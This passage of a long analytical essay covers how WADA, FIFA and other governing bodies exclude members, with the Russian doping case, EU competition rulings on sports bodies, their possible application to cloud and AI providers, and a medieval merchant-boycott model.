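4. The signatory can accept the proposal or dispute it. If there is a dispute, WADA must take the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a tribunal in Switzerland, and show that a breach is more likely than not. The arbitrators can reduce the proposed penalty but cannot increase it.
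5. All other signatories must enforce the result. The excluded body regains its standing when it has met the conditions.

Signatories can get more than a year to correct a breach. WADA audited Kenya's anti-doping agency in May 2024 and did not formally allege non-compliance until September 2025, when the agency had still not met several critical requirements, according to WADA. By comparison, Google's published cloud terms give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach.

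Penalties depend on the seriousness of the breach. For a "critical" breach, the default penalties bar the country's representatives from the boards of sports bodies for at least a year and can bar its athletes from the next Games. Penalties for lesser breaches also increase with delay. Under an annex to the standard that WADA published in 2019, a signatory that has not met its conditions after 12 months must pay for an outside body to supervise all its anti-doping work. Fines cannot exceed $100,000, so WADA relies on exclusion to deter a large country.

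### The Moscow laboratory's data

RUSADA first lost its standing in November 2015, after a German television documentary led WADA to investigate and confirm widespread doping in Russian athletics. The following year Grigory Rodchenkov, a former director of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, revealed that the state had organised a cover-up. An inquiry by the law professor Richard McLaren supported his account.

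CAS's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020) describes how the scheme worked. When a first screening suggested that a Russian athlete's sample would test positive, a go-between obtained the athlete's name from RUSADA. A deputy sports minister then decided whether to "save" the athlete by having the laboratory report the sample as clean. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, officials also swapped athletes' urine samples.

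To bring cases against individual athletes, WADA needed the laboratory's database and raw measurements for 2011 to 2015. For years Russia refused to hand them over, saying that criminal investigators had sealed them. In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA on condition that it deliver authentic data, and warned that failing to do so would count as a critical breach.

A WADA team copied the data in January 2019. A whistle-blower had given WADA an earlier copy of the database in 2017, so investigators could compare the two. They found that someone had altered and deleted results, partly while WADA's team was in the laboratory copying the data. Someone had also planted messages to suggest that Rodchenkov had been extorting money from athletes. At the time, the laboratory was supposedly a crime scene controlled by a police agency that answers to Russia's president.

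On 9 December 2019 the Executive Committee unanimously proposed four years of penalties. Russia could not host or bid for the Olympics or world championships, its flag could not fly there, and its government and Olympic officials could not attend. Russian athletes could take part only as neutrals, and only if they showed that the tampering did not implicate them. RUSADA disputed the proposal before the end of the month, so WADA took the dispute to court.

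### Why the court cut four years to two

RUSADA argued that it had never had access to the laboratory's data, and after the ruling it complained that it was being punished over "an obligation that in principle it could not fulfill" (RUSADA, 2021). The court accepted that nobody had shown RUSADA itself had touched the data, but held it responsible because the standard makes a signatory answerable for the result, whoever caused it. Otherwise any government could wreck its country's anti-doping system without consequences by keeping the national agency uninvolved.

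The arbitrators had no doubt about the tampering and agreed that the breach "could hardly be more serious". But on 17 December 2020 they set the penalties at two years. They gave three reasons. The standard's usual periods for a critical breach are shorter than four years. WADA had said that it meant to cover only one summer and one winter Games. And penalties must be proportionate, meaning that together they should go no further than their purpose requires.

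WADA had argued that the court did not need to apply its own test of proportionality. The arbitrators disagreed. They noted that the review committee had finished its 26-page recommendation four days after receiving the last expert report, which suggested to them that proportionality may not have been the committee's main concern.

Shortening the period had less effect than it seems, because the pandemic had moved the Tokyo Olympics to 2021 and two years from the ruling still covered one summer and one winter Games. Four years from the same date would also have covered Paris in 2024.

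The court's changes to the rules for athletes mattered more. It refused to make athletes prove that they had nothing to do with the tampering, partly because the data came to at least 23 terabytes and WADA had not explained how an athlete could search it. WADA itself had held the data for almost two years and could have used it to bring cases. The court therefore excluded only athletes whom another ruling already barred, and admitted that this exclusion was "one of form rather than substance". It needed a formal exclusion because the standard mentions neutral status only as a way to soften an exclusion.

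### Competing as "ROC"

The other Russians could compete without their flag or anthem. Their uniforms could use the colours of the flag and could include the word "Russia" if "neutral athlete" was at least as prominent. The IOC had them compete as "ROC", the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee, and replaced the anthem with music by Tchaikovsky.

Under the penalty that newspapers called a ban, Russia sent a bigger team to Tokyo than it had sent to Rio in 2016 under its own flag. About 330 athletes competed as ROC in Tokyo and won 71 medals. Sports bodies had excluded more than 100 Russians from Rio over doping, so Russia sent only about 280 athletes, who won 56 medals. At the 2022 Winter Games in Beijing, about 210 athletes competed as ROC and won 32 medals.

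Russian athletes had told the court they feared that neutral status would hurt their results and drive away sponsors. The arbitrators were sceptical, pointing out that Russians won 17 medals as neutrals at the 2018 Winter Games, against 15 under their own flag in 2010. This comparison covers only two Games, but it fits what happened in Tokyo and suggests that neutral status is a mild penalty.

The court barred government ministers, members of parliament and the president from the Olympics and world championships, but made an exception for anyone the host country's leader invited. Vladimir Putin attended the opening ceremony in Beijing as Xi Jinping's guest.

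### Russia's standing in late 2026

The two-year penalties ended in December 2022, but RUSADA has not regained its standing. WADA audited it remotely in September 2022 and found that Russian law did not match the Code. According to *Гендир WADA* (Simonenko, 2026), WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, explained that Russian law followed the UNESCO treaty, whose wording has never changed, while WADA has revised the Code several times. Russia could therefore comply with its treaty with other governments and still breach the sports bodies' Code.

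WADA alleged non-compliance again in September 2023, and RUSADA disputed it. The new court case paused in autumn 2025 and resumed in March 2026, according to Sport Mail's *Дегтярев рассказал, когда ждет визита экспертов WADA в Россию*. On 24 June Putin signed a law that brought Russia's rules into line with the Code, and WADA told the sports ministry that the case would close once the two sides settled the costs, according to Vedomosti's *WADA уведомило Минспорт России, что спор с РУСАДА близится к завершению* (2026). In August the sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, said RUSADA might well regain its standing in the autumn, according to RIA Novosti's *Дегтярев рассказал, когда WADA полностью восстановит РУСАДА* (2026).

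That did not happen, because WADA must first audit RUSADA in Moscow. In November WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said it was hard to send a team "where the drones are landing" and that he had very limited trust in RUSADA (Axon, *Doping-Trust in Russian anti-doping system remains 'very limited', WADA chief says*). Russia says the experts would be safe.

Sport-Express' *У ВАДА больше нет претензий к законам России* calls this a double standard, since anti-doping agencies in the Middle East have kept working through a war and WADA is lenient towards India, which has the most positive tests. The comparison is imperfect because those agencies are not trying to regain a standing they lost through tampering. But Russia has a fair complaint about the procedure, because RUSADA cannot meet the last condition on its own and WADA has set no date for the visit.

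The war in Ukraine has kept far more Russians out of competition than doping did. After the invasion in February 2022, the IOC urged federations to exclude them, and the football federations did so within days. Only 15 Russians competed at the Paris Olympics, all as neutrals. The IOC also suspended the Russian Olympic Committee for absorbing sports bodies in occupied parts of Ukraine. It provisionally lifted that suspension in July 2026, and several federations now admit Russians again.

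### Too weak, or collective punishment

Under this procedure, a court heard both sides and publicly found that people in or working for the Russian state had falsified evidence. RUSADA also had to pay WADA $1.27 million towards the investigation. It is harder to show that exclusion changed Russia's behaviour. The best evidence is the 2026 law, which Degtyarev openly presented as a step towards regaining the agency's standing. The Code forbids the IOC and federations to accept hosting bids from a country whose agency lacks that standing. But Russia took almost three years to make what Niggli described as adjustments to some definitions, and nobody has yet been able to check whether officials have stopped interfering.

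Critics who found the penalty too weak have a strong point about the lost evidence. The tampering affected thousands of samples, and the court said nobody will ever know how many cheats escaped because of it. A country that destroys evidence and then competes under its initials may well have gained more than it lost. Brooklyn Law School's *CAS reduces Russia Doping Sanctions, in Blow to Clean Athletes* criticizes the reduced penalty. WADA itself regretted that the court had let uncleared athletes compete.

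Play the Game (2020), an organisation that campaigns for better governance in sport, predicted that the ruling would not end the controversy. It pointed to Yuriy Ganus, who as head of RUSADA had spoken openly about the failings of Russian sport and admitted that someone had changed the data. He lost his job in August 2020, officially for spending too much on taxis. The threat of exclusion may have been meant to strengthen reformers inside Russia, but it did not protect Ganus, the most prominent of them.

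Russian athletes and sports bodies argued that even neutral status was collective punishment. More than 40 athletes joined the case, and nobody challenged the clean records of those who gave evidence. They also noted that when WADA acted against the agencies of Nigeria and North Korea in 2018, it put no restrictions on athletes. The court replied that the ban on collective punishment belongs mainly to criminal law and the law of war, and that the European Convention on Human Rights does not specifically prohibit such punishment. It also held that the restrictions did not punish the athletes, because they were not imposed for anything the athletes had done.

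The distinction is clear in law, but a swimmer who has never failed a test and cannot hear her anthem is unlikely to feel it. Her complaint would have been much stronger against WADA's original proposal, under which innocent athletes could have missed the Games because they could not prove their innocence. The court's version let them continue their careers, but without national symbols such as the anthem.

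The two groups of critics disagree about what exclusion is for. To put pressure on a government, a penalty has to take away something the government values, such as medals, and that means excluding innocent people. If the aim is to protect other competitors, the penalty should remove the athletes who doped, but the tampering had destroyed much of the evidence needed to identify them. The court mostly spared the athletes. That was probably the fairer choice on the evidence before it, though it left the penalty with little power to deter other governments.

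### The United States stops paying

WADA has even less power over a government that refuses to pay. In early 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. Chinese authorities concluded that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food, WADA did not challenge this, and the swimmers remained free to compete in Tokyo. The case became public in 2024. WADA commissioned an investigation that cleared its conduct, but American politicians of both parties were not satisfied.

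The United States withheld its dues to WADA for 2024 under President Biden and for 2025 and 2026 under President Trump, and now owes $11.4 million. A February 2026 law blocks payment until outside experts audit how WADA's leadership does its job, according to AP's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand* (2026). WADA refused the audit, saying it already has independent financial audits and that no government may attach conditions to its dues. It said there would be "chaos" if every government did so, according to Hindustan Times' *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*.

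Each dollar a government doesn't pay can cost WADA two, because the Olympic Movement matches only what governments pay. WADA ran a deficit of $3.1 million in 2024, and has since left jobs vacant and reduced research funding. Extra payments from other governments have made up much of the loss, and the 2027 budget is 8.5% higher than this year's. Russia paid more than $1 million a year from 2020 to 2022, while it was under penalty, according to Athletics Illustrated's *WADA and USADA at it again*. Banking sanctions have hindered its later payments.

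WADA has imposed only an automatic penalty on the United States. A country that does not pay cannot have a representative on WADA's top bodies, so the American member lost his seat on the Executive Committee.

An earlier WADA proposal would have gone much further by limiting a non-paying country's right to bid for major events, according to Fox Mandal's *WADA proposes additions to the Anti-Doping Code on governments withholding funds*. Canada's anti-doping body, CCES (2024), objected that the Code should not penalise governments, which never signed it, and said WADA should raise the matter under the UNESCO treaty. Rahul Gupta, the American member at the time, led the effort that defeated the proposal in 2024. In 2025 European governments examined a legal opinion on whether WADA could penalise states at all, according to the Council of Europe.

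The idea returned in March 2026 with three levels of penalty. The harshest would bar a government's representatives from the Olympics and world championships, which could include Trump at the 2028 Games in Los Angeles, according to WSOC-TV's *WADA to weigh barring Trump, US officials from LA Olympics*. Gupta called it "ludicrous" and asked how a Swiss foundation would stop a president from going anywhere in his own country.

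WADA replied that the rule would not apply retroactively and so would not cover Los Angeles, according to Reuters' *WADA refutes report it is mulling rule that could bar US officials*. But WTOP News' *WADA delays decision over potential ban of Trump from major sporting events* (2026) noted that the draft did not state this. The Executive Committee postponed the matter until September. Accounts of that meeting and of the board's November meeting mention no decision on penalties, so WADA has apparently not adopted any.

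WADA cannot treat the United States as it treated Russia. RUSADA had itself failed to meet a condition for keeping its standing, whereas the US Anti-Doping Agency does not owe the unpaid dues and has broken no rule. Excluding American athletes would also punish people who have no say in the matter and upset the broadcasters and sponsors who pay for the Olympics. The IOC has a more credible threat. When it awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City in July 2024, it reserved the right to take them away if the United States did not respect WADA's authority.

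In September the Executive Committee voted to keep a host country's anti-doping agency from planning tests or choosing which athletes to test at the Games, starting in 2027. The White House's drug policy director, Sara Carter, objected that this would add costs and complications in Los Angeles. Because the United States had lost its seat, she had to ask the IOC's representatives to vote against the change, which the committee approved unanimously, according to Xiang (2026), in *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition*.

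## Football and skating: government interference, rival events and the courts

WADA struggles to discipline governments because they never signed its Code. FIFA, which governs world football, has the same problem but deals with it more bluntly. When a government or court interferes in a national football association, FIFA suspends the association, which bars all the country's teams from international football.

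The statutes of FIFA (2024) require each association to manage its own affairs "without undue influence from third parties" and to choose its leaders democratically. If a minister or a judge installs someone else, FIFA recognises neither that person nor their decisions. It can punish the association even if the interference was not its fault, much as the arbitrators held RUSADA responsible for data it had never touched.

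FIFA's Council can suspend an association immediately, without a vote of the members. The suspension lapses at the next annual Congress unless three quarters of the associations present confirm it. Until then the association loses its vote, its place in competitions and its share of FIFA's development programmes, and no other association may play against it. The article on suspension sets no fixed period for the association to correct the problem, whereas WADA gave Kenya's agency more than a year.

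A government isn't a member of FIFA and has no obligations to it. But its voters want to watch their national team, and no rival federation offers a substitute for the World Cup. FIFA expects the public to blame the politicians if the team misses matches, and the politicians to decide that controlling the football association isn't worth the trouble.

### India, August 2022

Praful Patel had run the All India Football Federation since 2009 and stayed in office past the 12-year limit without new elections, according to DW's *FIFA suspends All India Football Federation* (2022). In May 2022 India's Supreme Court removed him and appointed three administrators to run the federation, rewrite its constitution and organise a vote. FIFA and the Asian confederation agreed on a roadmap rather than suspending India at that point. The federation was to approve its new statutes in the first week of August,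 according to Inside World Football's *India warned by FIFA and AFC to stick to election roadmap* (2022).

On 3 August the court changed the sequence, ordering quick elections and leaving the constitution for later. The Committee of Administrators (2022) told the court that the state football associations and the central government had accepted the change. Two days after the order, FIFA and the Asian confederation warned the federation in a letter that it risked a ban if it did not follow the roadmap. It could also lose the Under-17 Women's World Cup, which India was to host from 11 October.

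The administrators assured FIFA on 7 August that they were on course. NDTV's *FIFA Suspends India* gives the events of the following week. On 10 August the administrators filed a contempt petition against Patel, accusing him of interfering with the court's proceedings, and on 11 August the court warned the state associations about meetings he attended. The election was due on 28 August, and the list of voters on 13 August included 36 eminent players, among them the former national captain Bhaichung Bhutia. FIFA opposed giving votes to individuals, and told the sports ministry on 15 August that it had not changed its mind.

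By then the Bureau of the FIFA Council, a small group that takes urgent decisions, had already voted to suspend India. It voted on 14 August, and the federation learned of the decision the next day. According to *FIFA Bans India's AIFF* (Jain, 2022), FIFA's letter cited the court's order of 3 August. FIFA (2022) announced the suspension on 16 August with two conditions for lifting it: the order that created the committee had to be repealed, and the federation's own staff had to regain full control of its daily affairs.

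The government had begun talking to FIFA on 15 August and met it again on 18 August, according to the Supreme Court of India (2022). The government told the judges that the tournament was in jeopardy and that Indian national and club teams could no longer play international matches. The women's team of one club, Gokulam Kerala, had already flown to Uzbekistan for an Asian tournament and could not take part.

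On 22 August the court ended the administrators' mandate at the request of the sports ministry, which had consulted FIFA on how to save the tournament, according to NDTV's *Supreme Court Terminates Mandate Of CoA For AIFF* (2022). The court also postponed the election by a week so that the electorate could change. On 23 August the federation asked FIFA to reconsider the suspension, as The Quint's *AIFF Writes to FIFA, Requests Lifting of Suspension After Supreme Court Verdict* (2022) reports. FIFA (2022) lifted it on 26 August, and India hosted the tournament in October.

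Eight days after the vote in the Bureau, a private Swiss association had got the highest court of India, a country of 1.4 billion people, to dismiss the court's own committee. The date of the tournament was probably a large part of the reason, because every day of delay made it harder to keep the event in India.

It is less clear whether Indian football became more independent. The court achieved its first aim, since Patel did not get his job back. But the state associations then elected Kalyan Chaubey, a former goalkeeper and a politician in India's governing party, over Bhutia by 33 votes to 1. DW notes that politicians commonly run Indian sports federations. FIFA's rule allows this if the politician wins the federation's own election, even though it forbids a judge to remove a president who has overstayed his term.

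### Pakistan's longer suspension

FIFA suspended Pakistan's football federation in April 2021, after a rival group of football officials seized the headquarters from the "normalisation committee" FIFA had appointed to run the federation. FIFA lifted the suspension at the end of June 2022, once the committee had regained the premises and could manage the federation's money (FIFA, 2022).

Pakistan had much less to lose than India. Cricket is far more popular there than football, the men's football team had never won a World Cup qualifier, and the country had no tournament about to begin. The people occupying the building were the ones who had to back down, and they stood to lose their positions if they left.

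FIFA suspended Pakistan again on 6 February 2025, this time because the federation's members had not adopted the constitution that FIFA wanted. They then approved it unanimously, and FIFA lifted the suspension on 2 March (FIFA, 2025). Delegates could meet the condition with a vote at one meeting, which helps to explain why the suspension lasted less than four weeks.

The normalisation committees complicate FIFA's argument about independence. Its statutes let it remove an association's leaders in exceptional circumstances and appoint replacements, which is roughly what the Indian court did. FIFA can reply that it acts under rules its members voted for, and that a federation run by judges may later be run by a minister. That is a fair reason to distrust outside intervention in general, but a weak objection to a court removing a president whose term has expired.

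### Russia and the question of consistency

Russia's exclusion in 2022 followed its invasion of Ukraine, not interference in its football association. On 27 February, three days after the invasion began, FIFA said that Russian teams could keep playing in neutral stadiums, without flag or anthem, as the "Football Union of Russia". Poland, which was due to play Russia in a World Cup play-off the next month, refused to play it under any name. Sweden and the Czech Republic, the possible next opponents, also refused. On 28 February FIFA and UEFA, which governs European football, barred all Russian national teams and clubs until further notice.

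The Russian association remained a member of both bodies, so this measure was narrower than India's suspension, but it had no stated condition for return. The association and four clubs appealed to CAS, which dismissed the appeals in July 2022. The arbitrators accepted that Russian players and clubs bore no responsibility for the war, but held that the need for safe and orderly competitions outweighed the harm to them.

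Critics argue that FIFA applies no consistent rule for excluding countries. It didn't exclude the United States or Britain after they invaded Iraq in 2003. In May 2024 the Palestinian Football Association asked FIFA to suspend Israel over the war in Gaza and over clubs based in West Bank settlements. FIFA took legal advice and passed the matter to its committees, and Israel played in the qualifiers for the 2026 World Cup. FIFA's statutes require it to be politically neutral except in matters that affect its own objectives, and forbid discrimination against a country on political grounds. It is hard to find a principle in those clauses that justifies excluding Russia but not the United States, Britain or Israel.

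Defenders of the decision answer that FIFA acted because it could not complete its fixtures when Russia's opponents refused to play, not because it had judged the war. It faced no comparable refusal over Iraq or Gaza. They can also cite Yugoslavia, which football's authorities excluded from the 1992 European Championship after the United Nations imposed sanctions.

This explains the different treatment reasonably well, but it makes exclusion depend on how many opponents are angry enough to forfeit a match. A state with powerful allies is safe under such a standard whatever it does. If the exclusion was meant to change Russian policy, it has failed, since Russia missed the 2022 and 2026 World Cups and kept fighting.

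### Skaters who wanted to race for someone else

The International Skating Union (ISU) had a business to protect when it threatened skaters, whereas FIFA faced no rival in India, Pakistan or Russia. The ISU is the only body for speed skating and figure skating that the IOC recognises, and it earns money by staging championships. Anyone else who wanted to hold an international skating event needed its permission. Skaters who took part in an unauthorised event risked exclusion from all competitions for a set period or for life, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-124/21 P* (2023).

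The penalty applied to the athletes, but it also stopped the rival organiser, who could not hold a race without good skaters. Few professionals would give up the Olympics for a single well-paid event.

Two speed skaters complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. In 2017 the Commission found the rules unlawful and ordered the ISU to end the infringement, but did not fine it. The ISU lost its main argument in the EU's lower court in 2020 and again in the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, on 21 December 2023. According to the Court's summary of the judgment, *International Skating Union v European Commission and Others* (2023), the central reason was that the ISU could admit or shut out its rivals at its discretion, and no clear criteria limited that power.

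### The Super League

The same court ruled on football's Super League the same day. Twelve leading clubs, among them Real Madrid, Barcelona and Manchester United, had announced a new European competition in 2021. FIFA and UEFA threatened to punish clubs and players who took part. Their rules meant they could ban clubs from all their competitions and players from their national teams. The company behind the project sued in Madrid, and the Spanish judge asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

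The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023) accepts that football needs common rules. A shared calendar and promotion on merit require someone to coordinate competitions, and a governing body may require approval for new ones and punish those who ignore it. But FIFA and UEFA also sell competitions of their own. A business that decides whether its competitors may enter the market has a conflict of interest, so the Court requires safeguards against abuse. It set out four requirements for rules on approval and penalties:

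| Requirement | What it means for a governing body |
|---|---|
| Transparent | It publishes clear and precise criteria before it applies them. |
| Objective | It decides on grounds that a court can check, and not at its own discretion. |
| Non-discriminatory | It asks no more of a rival's event than of its own, and sets no condition that a rival cannot in practice meet. |
| Proportionate | It fits each penalty to the nature, duration and seriousness of the breach. |

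The Court also requires the application procedure to have time limits that leave a newcomer a real chance of entering the market, because a body that took three years to answer could block a rival event without refusing it.

The Spanish court said FIFA's and UEFA's rules met none of these requirements. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore held that such rules abuse a dominant position and restrict competition. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21* (2023), the Court did not hold that anyone had to approve the Super League.

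### When a justification is still open

Sports bodies can often defend a rule that limits competition by showing that it serves a legitimate public interest, is necessary for that purpose, and restricts competition no more than it has to. Anti-doping rules, for example, keep some athletes out of races to make the races fair. The Court of Justice had accepted this defence for them in 2006, in a case about the permitted level of the steroid nandrolone.

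That defence is not available when restricting competition is the rule's "object", which in EU law means that the rule is so harmful by nature that nobody needs to prove its effects. A discretionary power to keep out rivals falls into this category even if the officials who wrote it wanted to protect the sport.

The body can then rely only on an economic defence, and it must prove all four parts with evidence:

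1. The rule produces real efficiency gains, large enough to make up for the harm to competition.
2. Users, who in football include fans, players and small clubs, receive a fair share of those gains.
3. No less restrictive measure would achieve the same gains.
4. Some effective competition survives.

UEFA could argue, for instance, that its control of the calendar pays for grassroots football. It would have to quantify that benefit and show that it outweighs the loss of rival competitions. The Court left that assessment to the Spanish judge, but observed that the rules allowed FIFA and UEFA to prevent all competition, which would mean the fourth part was not met. A dominant body can also plead that its conduct was objectively necessary, but the Court ruled this out for discretionary rules.

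Bodies can avoid most of this trouble by writing better rules. UEFA amended its approval procedure in June 2022, according to LexBlog, so a new league would have faced different rules by the time of the judgment.

Court victories could remove an unlawful threat to the Super League, but the project still lacked clubs. Its backers won again in October 2025, when a Madrid appeal court dismissed the appeals by UEFA, the Spanish league and the Spanish federation, according to Clifford Chance (2025), the law firm that represented the project. But most of the founding clubs had withdrawn within days of the 2021 announcement, after furious fan protests, and no new club publicly joined after the 2023 ruling. Barcelona left in February 2026. Days later Real Madrid, the last club still pursuing the project, reached an agreement with UEFA that, according to Newsday (2026), signalled the project's formal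 end. The agreement will settle their lawsuits only once both sides have carried it out, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *End in sight for Super League legal battle* (2026).

### Who reviews the sports court

Athletes and clubs who want to contest an exclusion usually have to go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Switzerland. Appeals from CAS are limited and go to Swiss judges, who cannot refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice because Switzerland is outside the EU. A federation could therefore break EU competition law and have its decision upheld without any EU court examining it. In the skating case, the Court of Justice held that this arrangement had reinforced the International Skating Union's infringement.

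The EU's Court of Justice went further on 1 August 2025 in a case about RFC Seraing, a small Belgian club. Seraing had sold an investment company a share of the future transfer fees for some of its players, and FIFA banned such deals in 2015. FIFA fined the club and barred it from signing players for four transfer windows. The Court of Arbitration for Sport largely upheld the punishment in 2017 but shortened the signing ban, according to Courthouse News. Belgian courts then treated that ruling as final.

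The Court of Justice ruled that they could not do so unless a court in an EU country had checked the award against the EU's fundamental rules. Agence Europe's *National courts have power to review decisions of arbitral tribunals* gives the main reason, which is that federations generally impose arbitration on athletes and clubs. According to White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling*, the judges accepted that a sport may want one tribunal to settle disputes uniformly. They did not reject compulsory arbitration as such.

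Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* objects that the ruling encourages judges to reopen awards outside the usual proceedings for annulling or enforcing them. Courts in different countries could then rule differently on the same ban. Without the ruling, though, a small club facing a worldwide federation would have had no EU judge consider its main argument.

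In July 2026 the Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to discipline within a national sport. Italy's football federation had banned two former Juventus directors for 24 months over false accounts, and FIFA had extended the bans worldwide. Italian law let the ordinary courts award damages for a wrongful ban but not cancel it. The Court held that sports bodies may impose such bans to keep competition fair, under clear and proportionate criteria. It also held that a court must be able to suspend or annul a ban. According to White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU*, a tribunal within the sport can do this only if it is a genuine court, independent and established by law.

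Another judgment from the same day, on FIFA's rules for players' agents, was more favourable to the rule-makers. The Court held that FIFA may pursue public-interest aims, such as protecting young players from unscrupulous agents, even though no government asked it to. It was much more sceptical of a rule that limited when agents could approach a player who had an exclusive contract with another agent, because that agent was exempt. FIFA (2026) welcomed the judgment as confirming its authority. Latham & Watkins' *The CJEU’s Next Wave on Sports and Competition* (2026) is more cautious and stresses that a German court must still decide whether most of the rules are proportionate.

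### Technology companies that set rules and compete

None of these sports rulings concerns a technology company, so applying them to one is an inference, though a reasonable one in some cases because the same competition law covers every kind of business. The Court also said that safeguards matter even more when a dominant firm has gained its power over rivals through its own conduct rather than from a government. FIFA and UEFA had no legal monopoly either, but it was enough that nobody could run a viable competition without them.

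Apple is probably the closest match. It decides which apps most iPhone owners can install, and it offers its own apps and AI assistant. The rulings would not stop it from removing an app that makes sexual images of real women, since a dominant company may set and enforce rules. But they require precise criteria published in advance, which is hard to reconcile with Apple's standard of "I'll know it when I see it", and Apple would have to hold its own assistant to the rules it applies to Grok. The Court of Justice took a similar approach outside sport in February 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to let a car-charging app work with Android Auto. It held that a dominant company can break the law by denying access to a platform it built for other firms' apps, even if those firms could survive without it.

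SpaceX has the same conflict of interest as the ISU, because it rents computing power to Anthropic while selling a competing model. Musk's "harm humanity" standard would fail every part of the Court's test, but the test applies to dominant companies and associations of companies. SpaceX has about 3% of the cloud market, and Anthropic also rents from three larger providers. A supplier in that position can generally end a contract for any reason if it gives the agreed notice. European law would also apply only if the effects reached the European market.

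The rulings are even less relevant to Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 or Anthropic's two limits on military use. Neither company was competing with its customer, so neither gained a market by refusing. Their decisions may still have been unfair, for example because there was no independent appeal, but the sports cases don't make them unlawful.

If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to refuse any customer that used their clouds for mass surveillance, an excluded customer could not simply move to another big provider, so the rule would have far more force than Microsoft's policy has alone. But an agreement among competitors about whom to refuse is the sort of conduct that competition authorities look at first. The companies would want to rely on the public-interest defence that protects anti-doping rules, but the Court has developed that defence mainly for professional and sporting associations,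 and nobody knows whether it would cover a group of cloud companies. They would have a better chance if they published their criteria, scaled penalties to the breach and allowed appeals to someone outside the three firms.

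## When withholding changes the customer's behaviour

If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to refuse customers who ran mass surveillance, each would be tempted to take the business the other two had turned away. Medieval merchants had the same problem when they boycotted foreign rulers. A ruler could promise traders safety, wait until they arrived with their goods, and then rob them or let his subjects do it. The traders rarely had an army to send, so they could only withhold their trade and the taxes they paid on it. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) uses a mathematical model to work out when such a boycott would protect them. The merchants in the model correspond to AI providers, and the ruler to a customer who may break the rules.

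### Why the injured merchants could not protect themselves

In the model, x merchants visit a city each year and their trade is worth f(x). This value peaks at x* merchants, the efficient volume of trade. The city takes a share τ of the value in tax and spends a share c on protecting the merchants, so it keeps (τ − c)f(x). If it leaves some merchants unprotected, it saves their portion of the protection costs. The term γ is the value to the city today of an income of 1 in every later year.

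Suppose trade is worth x(2,000 − x) when x merchants come, which peaks at 1,000,000 with 1,000 merchants. The city taxes trade at 10%, spends 5% on protection and has a γ of 9. Cheating one merchant saves it 50. If he never returns, trade falls by only 1, because the last merchant adds almost nothing at the peak. The city then loses 0.05 a year, worth 0.45 today, so it cheats him.

A somewhat wider boycott does not help much. If nine friends stay away with him, the city loses 45, which is still less than 50. Greif and colleagues prove that, in general, honest trade cannot last at the efficient volume if the number of merchants who hear of an abuse grows only in proportion to the number abused.

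If all 1,000 merchants leave, the city loses 50,000 a year, worth 450,000 today, while cheating every one of them once would save it only 50,000. A complete boycott deters the city whenever

c ≤ γ(τ − c)

The city now has to weigh the average merchant's future taxes instead of the last merchant's. For this, merchants needed an organisation to find out about abuses and announce a boycott to everyone.

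### Why the guild had to bind its own members

Announcing a boycott is not enough, because the city will offer favours to anyone who keeps trading. Its promises to them are also believable, since each merchant matters more to the city when few come. With 100 merchants left in the example, the city would save 95 by cheating one of them but lose about 810 in later taxes. It could credibly promise safety to as many as 941 merchants, whose trade would be worth over 99% of the original, so the boycott would hardly hurt it.

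In *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Greif (2006) restates the model and argues that guilds solved this problem through their power over members at home. A guild often had the sole right to retail trade in its town, or an exemption from tolls, and a member who broke a boycott could lose his share of these privileges. Flemish rules of 1240 barred such a member from selling, lodging or eating with the other merchants.

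German merchants left Bruges in 1280 over repeated abuses, along with most other foreign traders, and returned two years later with a new agreement. Bruges then respected the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its promises to the Germans, whose local association had no power over merchants back home.

In 1284 a group of German towns imposed an embargo on Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship. They posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers, and a famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. When Bremen refused to take part, the other towns expelled its merchants from all German trading posts abroad. By 1358 the towns had formed a league, the Hansa, and they boycotted Bruges under a rule that anyone who broke ranks would be excluded forever. Bruges offered trade privileges to Cologne, a member town, but Cologne refused. Some towns outside the league accepted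 similar offers, but Bruges still came to terms in 1360.

Cloud companies have less reason to join a boycott than medieval merchants did. The merchants were protecting their own goods and lives, while Amazon loses nothing when one of its customers spies on somebody else.

### Disputes about the history and the model

*The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds* (Dessí and Ogilvie, 2004) rejects the idea that guilds arose to restrain rulers. Most guilds consisted of local traders who rarely did business abroad, and a local ruler could punish them if they boycotted him. The paper found no evidence that merchants became safer when rulers gave guarantees to guilds instead of individuals. Rival guilds also caused much of the violence. When the ruler of Ceuta seized Genoese goods in 1231, Genoa sent its fleet.

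In their account, rulers sold guilds a monopoly in return for regular payments, and consumers bore the cost. Ogilvie (2014) similarly concludes in *The Economics of Guilds* that guilds mainly enriched their members and the politicians who protected them. Greif accepts that the Hansa later crushed competing traders, but argues that the monopoly theory does not explain why trade grew after rulers recognised foreign guilds. In North Africa, for instance, Genoese trade more than doubled after a security agreement in 1161 that cut customs duties only slightly. That example is better evidence for the importance of security than for that of guilds.

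The mathematics has critics too. The model assumes that a city which cheats one merchant in a thousand saves a thousandth of its protection costs, even if he brings almost no extra trade. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (2011), von der Fehr and Harbord propose instead that the city saves only the cost of protecting the extra trade. In the example above, it would then save 0.05 and lose 0.45, so the merchant's own threat would be enough to deter cheating. The paper also shows that merchants who boycott a city until it pays compensation can each have a private reason to keep boycotting, in which case the guild does not need to coerce them.

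These objections seriously weaken the model as an explanation of why guilds existed. They matter less for AI providers, because a customer who can switch to a nearly equal rival loses little when one provider withdraws, under either assumption about costs.

### A customer with a rival to turn to

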